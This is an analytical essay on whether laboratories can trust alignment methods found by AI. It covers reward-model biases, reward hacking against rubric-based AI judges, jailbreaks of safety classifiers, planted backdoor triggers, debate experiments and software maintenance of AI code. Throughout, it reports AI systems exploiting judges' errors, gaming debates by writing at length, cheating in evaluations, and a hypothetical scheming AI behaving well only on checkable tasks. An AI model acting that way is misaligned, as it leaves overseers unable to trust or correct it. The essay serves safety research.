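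Someone who knows everything about a reward model's preference data can still miss a bias in the model. Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models prompts that called for a one-word answer, such as naming the greatest thing ever, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. One developer had built two reward models from the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, and the Llama version forms of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The difference persisted, and they traced it to the base models' pre-training.

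Such biases also reach products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Several months later, staff noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". A reward signal meant to encourage this personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets they checked. These words had also spread to conversations without the personality, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

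OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. People came to understand this fault, but only after it had reached users, and partly because "goblin" is an easy word to count. There is no such word to search for when a model shades the truth to please a user.

### Judges that apply written principles

Human comparisons are slow to collect, so developers also use language models as judges. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, people write a list of principles and a model judges which answers follow them. In a more recent variant, the model judges answers against a rubric, which is a checklist specific to the prompt. People can read the rubric but not the process by which the model applies it.

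*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured what happens when a model trains against such a judge. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, rewarding it with the weighted share of the checklist that the judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and the researchers counted those that all three marked as unmet.

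During training, the share of wrong credits on medical questions grew from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The weak judge had seemed reasonable before training because it agreed with the three models on 83% of medical criteria. But that figure came from ordinary answers, and training rewarded whichever answers the judge wrongly accepted. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate during training.

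The researchers could still describe the mistakes. In about a third of the 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one, such as a drug's name without its dose. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made them about seven times as often.

The strong judge did not solve the problem, because the checklists left things out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that judges without a checklist preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. These judges were also AI models, a panel of three that agreed with human graders roughly as well as human graders agree with one another.

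Some errors do much more harm than others, and people cannot tell from a judge's accuracy alone which kind it makes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model against seven flawed checkers, on tasks where a program could compute the true reward for every answer. Checkers that still ranked the answers correctly, including an AI judge, did no harm. A checker that was too lenient lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment. *Checking the Checkers* describes a test in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

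AI judges have become less sensitive to the order in which they see answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts by the older judges, beyond what chance would explain, but at most 6 by the newer ones. The newer judges reacted as strongly as the older ones to an emotional tone or an added citation. Some of these reactions may be sound judgement, since the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may have been less clear.

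Asking several AI judges helps less than one might hope because they can share blind spots, like the ten tests in the earlier example. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper models that return a probability instead of a written verdict. The prompts that misled these models also tended to mislead the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries made up of repeated votes by one model. A formula that treated the votes as independent was typically wrong about the jury's accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while one that allowed for shared errors was wrong by less than one.

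### Classifiers and auditors

A safety classifier reads what users send and what the model writes, and blocks dangerous material such as instructions for making a weapon. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any forbidden request. In a later public challenge using a newer version, four people got past all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

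The classifier's owners can measure how often it blocks harmless messages, because they have plenty of those to test, but they have no comparable sample of future attacks. An attacker who can tamper with the training data could also plant a secret trigger. In April 2026 Anthropic studied when such a trigger could survive testing by people who see only the classifier's answers. Inspecting the data might reveal a trigger that this testing misses.

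The AI auditor is harder to evaluate, since nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Researchers therefore plant faults and count how many the auditor finds. AuditBench, which Anthropic released in March 2026, contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours planted for this purpose. In January, Anthropic's researchers had also found that their audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. Both tests used faults that people thought of in advance, so an auditor could find every planted fault and still miss one that arose by accident.

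The last example is the assistant itself, which all these components helped to shape. Lambert has written a book on every step of the training process, yet he says it is hard to answer what training on human feedback gives a model.

### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text. Fein and colleagues used this approach to repair some of the biases they had found. For hedging, they gave a reward model pairs of answers that differed only in whether they expressed doubt. They averaged the activity for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction p, scaled to length 1, that roughly marks hedging. They then removed it from the activity h before the model computed its score:

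h_new = h − (p · h) p

If p and h had two numbers each instead of thousands, p might be (0.6, 0.8) and h might be (5, 0). Then p · h = 3 and h_new = (3.2, −2.4), which has nothing left in the direction of p.

The method reduced the biases about length, hedging and the position of answers. With all three corrections, average accuracy on a standard test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing a model's agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced its agreement with right ones or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues do not claim to explain how the models arrive at their scores. Their method lets people remove a simple fault that they already suspect.

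Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a full explanation of how a model works. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered in May that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, though it could be one safeguard among several. In December his team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure whether its tools helped.

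Leo Gao of OpenAI argued the same month that full understanding was still the right goal. OpenAI had recently trained small networks in which most connections are zero, and researchers could pick out short, readable circuits in them. But such networks are very inefficient to train, and nobody has built a leading model that way.

Other tools use one learned model to explain another. In December 2025 Anthropic trained models to answer questions in ordinary language about a model's internal activity, and in April 2026 it published a method for getting a model to report behaviours it had learned in training. These tools may provide useful leads, but their explanations come from models that nobody can explain either, so people have to test those explanations like any other model output.

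Nobody can yet fully explain a leading AI assistant, but people can demand partial explanations, and the work on reward models shows that some are achievable.

### The argument from precedent

Someone who wants to use AI-found methods could argue that laboratories should be consistent. A laboratory will release an assistant trained on a reward model's scores, even though good reward models often favour agreement with a user's mistakes. It would be odd for the same laboratory to reject a one-page training recipe because nobody knows why it works, since the recipe is easier to read than the reward model and could go through the same tests.

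A common practice can still be a bad one, so the evidence on reward models could just as well be a reason for a laboratory to be stricter with them. But it isn't a reason to treat reward models differently from AI-produced alignment solutions.

A better reason is that people understand the process that produces a reward model, even though the model itself is opaque. They chose the raters, the instructions and the loss function, so they can predict some faults. For example, raters enjoy hearing that they are right, and Anthropic found in 2023 that human feedback probably contributes to sycophancy. Understanding the process also helps people find the cause when something goes wrong. OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward signal because its staff had designed that signal and knew what it was for.

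In the earlier example, a recipe changes a model's training whenever some unnamed quantity inside the model passes a threshold. The trained model is as opaque as any other, and the training process is opaque too. Nobody can guess what else the quantity might respond to, so testers don't know where to look for problems.

Even if nobody can interpret a reward model's score, people know what it is supposed to track, because they trained the model on human choices. They can also compare the score with new human choices at any time. They have no such reference for the unnamed quantity, so they can only observe whether the models the recipe produces do well on tests.

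This distinction isn't a reason to reject AI-found methods in general. People understand the recipes that Chen and colleagues published about as well as they understand the training of a reward model. They can't say exactly how the agent arrived at its idea, but they often can't explain the origin of a human colleague's idea either. People also don't fully understand ordinary training, as the inherited preference for "Love" or "Freedom" shows.

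The agents' search method adds a risk because they keep whatever scores well, and AI judges produce many of the scores. Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to score some benchmarks and language models to score others. In a further trial, they had twelve agents work for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, to directly optimize the models' results in Petri audits. If Petri's grader has a weakness, a recipe that exploits it could score highest, and a person reading the recipe might see nothing wrong. Choosing among a few hundred recipes probably exploits a judge's errors less than training directly on its scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

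A laboratory that accepts reward models therefore has no good reason to reject a readable AI-found recipe just because the laboratory can't fully explain why the recipe works. It should know what data the recipe uses and what errors the judges that selected it typically make, and it should keep other checks in place. Experience with reward models gives the laboratory much less reason to accept a recipe that depends on a signal nobody can interpret.

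The precedent also weakens as laboratories replace more of the people in the process with models. Reward models were at least trained on human choices. If copies of one model invent, check, grade and audit a method, human choices no longer offset the blind spots those copies share.

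## Can trust in the AI that found a solution replace understanding of it?

A laboratory might trust the AI that produced a method, or the other AI systems that reviewed it, enough to accept the method even if none of its staff can explain it. Carlsmith thinks that building superintelligence safely will probably require a deep understanding of the work. But he doesn't think people need to have that understanding themselves, because by then AI systems could be doing the building. People would still need good grounds for trusting those systems.

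### Judging the work and judging its author

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, most readers can't judge a string theory textbook's accuracy by following the physics, but they can find out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

People usually combine trust and understanding. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

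An invented calculation shows how much the author can matter. Suppose an honest programmer leaves a serious bug in 10% of programs, and reviewers catch 95% of these bugs. A dishonest programmer hides a bug in every program, and reviewers catch only 20% of those. If p is the probability that the programmer is dishonest, the chance that a serious bug gets through is

(1 − p) × 0.1 × 0.05 + p × 0.8

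This is about 0.6% if p is one in a thousand and about 8.5% if p is one in ten, with the same reviewers working equally carefully in both cases.

Researchers often know from long experience that a colleague is trying to do good work. For AI systems, Carlsmith suggests two substitutes for that experience. One is to study how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to harder ones. If people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to predict how it will do on level 3. The other is to read the AI's internal activity for signs of what it is trying to do. A scheming AI could defeat the first method by behaving well on every problem that people can check, and it might defeat the second too. Carlsmith therefore thinks people should use research from an AI that might be scheming only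 if they can judge the research itself very reliably.

### Clymer's conditions

The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer has described when it would be safe to let AI agents replace human safety researchers. He expects the handover to be gradual, and warns that people may keep formally approving the agents' work after they have stopped having any influence over it. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 100 full-time reviewers.

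Clymer compares handing over with the alternative of continued human oversight, since people also make mistakes, leak secrets and miss warnings. He thinks handing over is safer if two conditions hold:

- The agents are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the work.
- They are at least as trustworthy, and will remain so until the work is finished.

Developers could test AI agents' capability as employers test applicants, with conversations and samples of work. To establish a track record, they could train the agents on data that excludes all machine learning and safety research from 2024 and 2025, then see whether the agents reach the same results faster than people did.

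Establishing that the agents are trustworthy is harder. Clymer's main argument is that agents that behave safely in tests, and aren't faking it, will probably behave safely in similar work. But the work may amount to years of research, which no test fully resembles. He therefore expects the agents to keep testing one another as the work gets harder and to correct small lapses, though he admits he doesn't know whether this happens in practice. His argument also depends on the agents not all failing together. If they were copies of one model, a single persuasive bad idea could spread to all of them, leaving none to object.

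Neither condition requires people to understand the methods the agents discover. But people would have to know that the agents weren't pretending, and how to find that out is one of the central unsolved problems of alignment. One critic asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to report the good ones. He answered that developers could train agents to imitate how sensible people improve their views over time, then let the agents think for much longer. But an agent might learn only to look sensible, and people would still need a way to detect that.

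Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming. Even then, the AIs would have to do good work on confusing, open-ended problems where nobody can check the result. Redwood Research suggests deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Developers could also defer to AIs on some tasks and keep checking their work on others.

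### Debate

Laboratories can also use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. The method depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

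Suppose two AIs debate whether the training data for an AI-found method contains any of the test questions. One claims that it doesn't. The other points to training example 1,207 and test question 88, and the person judging the debate only has to compare them. That person can find the fault without reading the other examples, though finding it would normally take someone at grade 3, who has checked every step. The person must understand the claim and its assumptions (grade 1) and be able to check the disputed step, but doesn't need to know why the method works.

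Some debates never reach a step that the judge can check. Two AIs debating whether a model will stay honest once it controls a company's servers, for example, cannot point to the answer. An AI may also detect that a long argument contains a mistake without being able to show the judge where it is. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could judge new research in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them. He is more hopeful about judging alignment research of the quality that top human experts produce.

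Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about one of ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one of the statements, and in half the runs that statement was false.

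| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote among several people | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate group's 16-point improvement is unlikely to be chance, but the group started lower than the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. After the debate, people still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Voting helped somewhat, but further discussion among the participants added nothing. A laboratory shouldn't release a powerful model on a judgement of that quality.

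AI judges gained less from debate. Without planted beliefs, debate significantly improved only one of the five leading models that Carro and colleagues tried as judges, GPT-5.2, which went from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of a stronger AI and a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems. The stronger AI proposed an answer, and a second copy, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. In three pairs, the critic made the judge clearly more accurate, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to report its objection as an opinion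 instead of checking it. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. But it suggests that debate works only if the judge does some checking, and that a person who simply sides with the more impressive AI isn't providing oversight.

Developers can also use debate in training, by rewarding the AI that convinces the judge. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did this with mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). When a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed there much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. However, in early runs the critic learned to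 win almost every time by writing at great length, and the researchers had to understand this weakness in the judge to fix it by limiting the length of the criticism.

These oversight methods are all still in research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using them in production.

### Explanations written by an AI

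Instead of trusting an AI or judging a debate, people could ask the AI to explain its method and accept the method if the explanation makes sense. But this is close to consultancy, in which one AI makes its case and nobody argues against it. Consultancy didn't improve people's judgement in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

This result is partly due to the design, since the AI argued for a false statement half the time. A well-meaning automated researcher would be right more often. If its explanations were correct 95% of the time, a reader who believed every one would also be right 95% of the time. But that reader would be depending on the AI to be right and could not pick out the wrong 5%, which are the ones that matter for safety.

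Elasky and colleagues let the AI defend the answer it had actually chosen. Hearing its argument made the AI judges more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Human advocates can mislead too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which many judges made mistakes because a human adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Explanations may not always raise readers' confidence without improving their judgment. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Overall, 61.3% of answers were correct, compared with 74.0% when people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But even at 85 or more, a quarter of answers were wrong. None of these experiments used explanations of alignment methods, and readers of those may be experts with weeks to study them.

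The evidence does suggest how to make explanations more useful. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate, so a laboratory could require each explanation to come with a critique from another AI. They also note that AI critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invent problems. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems cooperate to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simpler points that a weak judge can verify. Readers of such an explanation would know which parts to check and could check them without taking either AI's word.

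### Pilots and doctors

Passengers trust pilots without knowing how to land an aircraft, and patients take drugs without knowing how they work. People have good reasons for trusting these experts, but only some of those reasons apply to AI, so it may be consistent to demand more of an AI that does research.

One basis for trusting an AI is its track record. A pilot in the United States generally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience before working for an airline, and it is easy to tell whether a flight landed safely. AI systems that do research also have records, such as the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August experiment. But those methods addressed failures that benchmarks already measured, so they provide little evidence about an AI's judgement on questions with no benchmark. Laboratories also replace their models every few months, and each new model needs its own record.

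A laboratory could build a better record by thoroughly studying a random sample of an AI's finished methods. If it studied 300 and found no sabotage, then by the 3 ÷ n formula from drug trials, sabotage would probably affect fewer than 1% of the AI's methods, though in a batch of 1,601 that could still mean about 16. The AI couldn't behave well only on the methods that people will check, because the laboratory would choose them after the work was done. But the reviewers would have to understand those 300 methods well enough to notice sabotage.

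Independent rivals also support trust in experts. A patient can ask a doctor at another hospital, who has no reason to cover up the first doctor's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that another copy of the same AI is a poor substitute because it shares the first copy's training, and so many of its errors. Different models did better when Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the judges were a mixture of models with different invented backgrounds, but slightly lowered it when they were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up correct views more often than mistaken ones. A laboratory that wants a second opinion should therefore ask another developer's model, although models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

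Experts also face consequences for their mistakes. A doctor can lose a licence, and a pilot can die in a crash. Developers can retrain or withdraw an AI, but nobody knows whether this prospect affects what it does. Clymer suggests offering agents rewards, such as digital currency for reporting one another's misconduct. This would work only if a misaligned agent responded to incentives roughly as people do.

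An AI's trustworthiness is in some ways easier to test than a doctor's. Its developer can give it the same task a thousand times and set traps for it, which no hospital could do to a surgeon. But other surgeons understand the operation, whereas Hardwig's chain of trust ends with the AI if its method is opaque.

### "Automation collapse"

Anthropic's experiments relied much less on trust in the agents than on tests that people had set. Irving and other researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this approach in *Automation collapse*, which divides automated safety research into three levels:

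1. People write the overall method for producing a safe AI system, and AI systems fill in details that people are confident can't make it unsafe.
2. AI systems invent the method, and people decide whether it is good by looking at test results from the models it produces.
3. AI systems invent the method, and people check the method and the reasoning behind it as well as the results.

The essay does not cover a fourth level, at which people trust the AI to know when it is right, because that level requires more capable AI.

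The essay denies that level 2, which seems to let people avoid both inventing and understanding the method, is a separate source of confidence. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model because an AI-written training method passed all its tests, and someone asks why an unsafe method would have failed them. The laboratory could study the method to see why it should be safe, but that is level 3. Or it could argue that its setup of agents, workspace and tests would catch any unsafe method the agents came up with. That is level 1, because people have designed a procedure that turns data into a safe AI system and are confident that the details supplied by AI can't make the system unsafe. Level 2 has then "collapsed" into level 1, and the procedure needs the same safety case as any alignment method that people write themselves.

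The same applies to weaker claims. A laboratory might admit that agents could exploit its tests but argue that they won't do so within a few hundred attempts. It would then have to explain why agents would need more attempts than that.

A laboratory could accept AI-found methods that it can't explain if it had an excellent case for its tests. But it must understand the tests, including why they would expose a bad method, and it can't get that understanding from any single result. Automation could still be useful, since agents may fill in the details much faster than people could.

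The case for relying on a solution that people don't understand is easier to make in some fields than in others. A drug trial that counts deaths measures the outcome that matters, so the argument for trusting it can be short. Alignment tests mostly measure proxies, so the argument has to cover the gap between the proxy and real behaviour. If a laboratory can make that argument, the essay recommends asking whether a simpler scheme would do. For example, a model trained specifically to provoke misbehaviour might replace a general research agent that invents its own experiments. The simpler scheme would be easier to analyse and might work with weaker, safer models.

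Checking the methods directly avoids the collapse but requires more from reviewers. An agent looking for misalignment might try thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until one makes the model misbehave, then claim that this could easily happen in ordinary use. Reviewers have to know how the agent found the result to see why it is poor evidence. One reader of the essay suggested that level 3 might collapse for the same reason as level 2. Reviewers' approval is useful evidence only if they can tell good AI-written arguments from bad ones, and the experiments with debate and consultancy suggest that people often can't. *Automation collapse* recommends that laboratories decide who will do the checking, and what evidence they will accept, before the agents start work.

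## Who can repair a solution that only its AI author understands?

A method that passes every check when a laboratory adopts it will still need changing later. Laboratories replace their models every few months, and a method tuned on one model may do worse on the next. Users also change, as when a model that used to help students starts handling insurance claims, where people have different reasons to mislead it. Eventually, somebody also finds a failure that no test covered.

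### An opaque method and a new base model

Take the earlier recipe that changes a model's training whenever an unnamed quantity passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quantity is

q = w · h

Here h is a list of 4,096 numbers describing the model's internal activity, and w is a list of 4,096 weights that the AI supplied. Whenever the average q over 1,000 fixed prompts rises above 0.7, the training program adds more examples of honest answers. The model misleads users in 12% of staged tests without this rule and in 3% with it.

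A year later the laboratory moves to a base model whose activity has 6,144 numbers, so the old weights no longer fit. Engineers at grade 2 can repeat every step of the recipe, but nobody knows how to derive the weights again. They run 10,000 texts through both models and choose new weights that make the new quantity match the old one as closely as possible. The match is good, with a correlation of 0.9, yet the new model misleads users in 8% of tests. The part that didn't match may be the part that mattered, or the threshold may be wrong. They try nine thresholds, with a training run for each, and the best one gives 6%, though some of that improvement may be luck.

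Someone at grade 5 would know what q measures. Suppose it rises when the model writes for whoever will grade the answer instead of the person who asked. She writes 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a grader, and finds the direction in the new model's activity that separates them. She sets the threshold from ordinary answers, and her first run gives 3%. If the new model also reasons in writing before it answers, she will know to check whether q should be measured before or after the reasoning, which the engineers with only the recipe would have no reason to do.

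### Programs that outlive their theory

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that ordinary software has the same problem. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a theory that the programmers hold, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which people who have a theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes.

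One of Peter Naur's examples is a compiler written by a team he calls group A. Group B had to extend it for a slightly larger programming language on a different computer, and had the full documentation, the annotated code and personal advice from group A. Several times, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and that would have ruined the compiler's structure. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but many miscellaneous additions had made it ineffective.

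Naur said a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and giving useful results. People notice only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called recovering the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised a new team to throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch. His evidence was a few cases that he or his acquaintances had seen. He also conceded that a new team might, with great effort, build a different theory, so his claim is mainly that the original theory is lost.

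An AI that can explain, justify and modify its method would pass much of Naur's test for having a theory, although he believed that theories belong to people. But an AI's theory may be even easier to lose than a team's. An agent that starts each attempt with only its notes, as those in Anthropic's August experiment did, may know little more about its earlier method than group B knew about the compiler.

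### How well do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig tested 35 students, academics and professional developers for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods and asked the participants, who had not expected this, to find them.

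| Code | Average time to produce it | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Produced with the chat model | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | none | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

The chat model saved about ten minutes of writing and added about half a minute to the search for errors. That is worthwhile for a single method the developer has just finished, but some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

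People who build software with a coding agent tend to understand the code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only general snippets. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, its users did little better than the others, although they had started from better code. The seven agent users who accepted changes one file at a time understood more than those who accepted changes without reading them, but still less than the average chatbot user. Reviewing code may therefore teach people less than writing it. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque,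 2025) likewise found that GitHub Copilot helped students change an existing program but did not help them understand it.

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, obtained a more reassuring result with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI help, and newcomers then extended the code without AI. The newcomers took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the original code had been written with AI help. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so people had still shaped all the code themselves.

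Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, examined more than 1,000 files in 100 open-source projects and found that human developers did the large majority of the maintenance on AI-generated files. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that humans made almost nine in ten later changes to agent-attributed code.

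Agents' code does not seem to need more changes than human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects and found that, at any given time, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to change than a human's, if every contribution counts equally. But agents' code can change more or less often than human code depending on the project and the method of counting. A low rate of change is also ambiguous, since developers may leave code alone because it works or because they are afraid to change it.

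### The Bun port

Anthropic's Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. Between 3 and 14 May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Some wrote or fixed code, while others, which saw only the proposed change, looked for reasons it was wrong. For much of the work, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He merged the result after it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on each platform.

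The port from Zig to Rust worked partly because people still understood the program afterward. The team stayed, and Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old structure, so that anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust code. He also read a lot of the Rust code side by side with the original.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one consistency check ran in every version of the Zig program, but its Rust counterpart is left out of the version that users get. The check contained a step that live page updates needed, so the updates failed for users but worked in the developers' test versions.

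In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asked why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed AI code. It is a good question, although Claude had reviewed every line and Sumner had reviewed some of them. Both men have a stake in the matter, since they had fallen out and Sumner works for the company that sells Claude. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of Rust files inside the program.

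In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names three conditions for repeating the rewrite's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. A laboratory with an opaque alignment method by definition has no engineer who knows the method very well, and its tests cover far less of what it cares about.

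### How a laboratory can lose the AI author

Developers retire their models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, less than two years after its release. Governments can also suspend a model. US export controls made Fable unavailable for a short time in the summer of 2026, and a laboratory that needed it to repair a safeguard during that time would have had to wait.

Even without a suspension, the same model may not be available a few months later. Anthropic's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the April experiment and on Opus 4.8 in August, and by the autumn other researchers were using Opus 5.5. A successor has different weights and may approach a problem differently. Sumner used a pre-release version of Fable, but the public can use only the finished version.

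People may also stop trusting the model while it is still available. In June 2026 METR reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. If a laboratory learns that a model cheats after adopting its methods, it can still ask the model how they work, but it has to doubt both the answers and the methods.

### What a laboratory can do about it

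One remedy is to store the model's weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights help if the model is retired or its successors have changed, but not if a government bans the model or people stop trusting it. An agent also works out a lot during a session that never enters its weights, so the laboratory has to keep the logs and tools too.

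Writing documentation at the time takes little effort, but it wasn't enough for Naur's group B, which had plenty of it. People can also overlook a written warning. In one file of the Bun port, Claude set the size of a block of memory to 64 and commented that the number was a placeholder until a later phase. It was never replaced, and large projects ran into the lower limit. Notes are most useful if they record what group A could have told group B in person, such as which alternatives failed and which changes would break the method. The August agents' mini-papers don't contain this information, because the agents wrote them before training.

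A second AI, from another developer, could read the method and the logs and try to work out its own theory. The Bun reviewers found serious mistakes without seeing the author's reasoning, such as memory that the program would free twice, though the reviewers were copies of the same model. A laboratory should try this while the original AI is still available. It could ask the second AI to predict the effects of ten changes to the method, or to move the method to a different small model, and compare the results with the author's.

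The laboratory can also follow Naur's advice and start again. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison, concluded from the port that Bun could be rewritten in almost any language within a week or two. Searching for a new alignment method can be similarly quick, as Anthropic's five-day search in April showed. The engineers with the 6% result might have done better to search again on the new base model than to imitate the old weights. But a new method may be just as opaque as the old one and have different hidden faults, and engineers can learn little about it from a year of experience with the old one.

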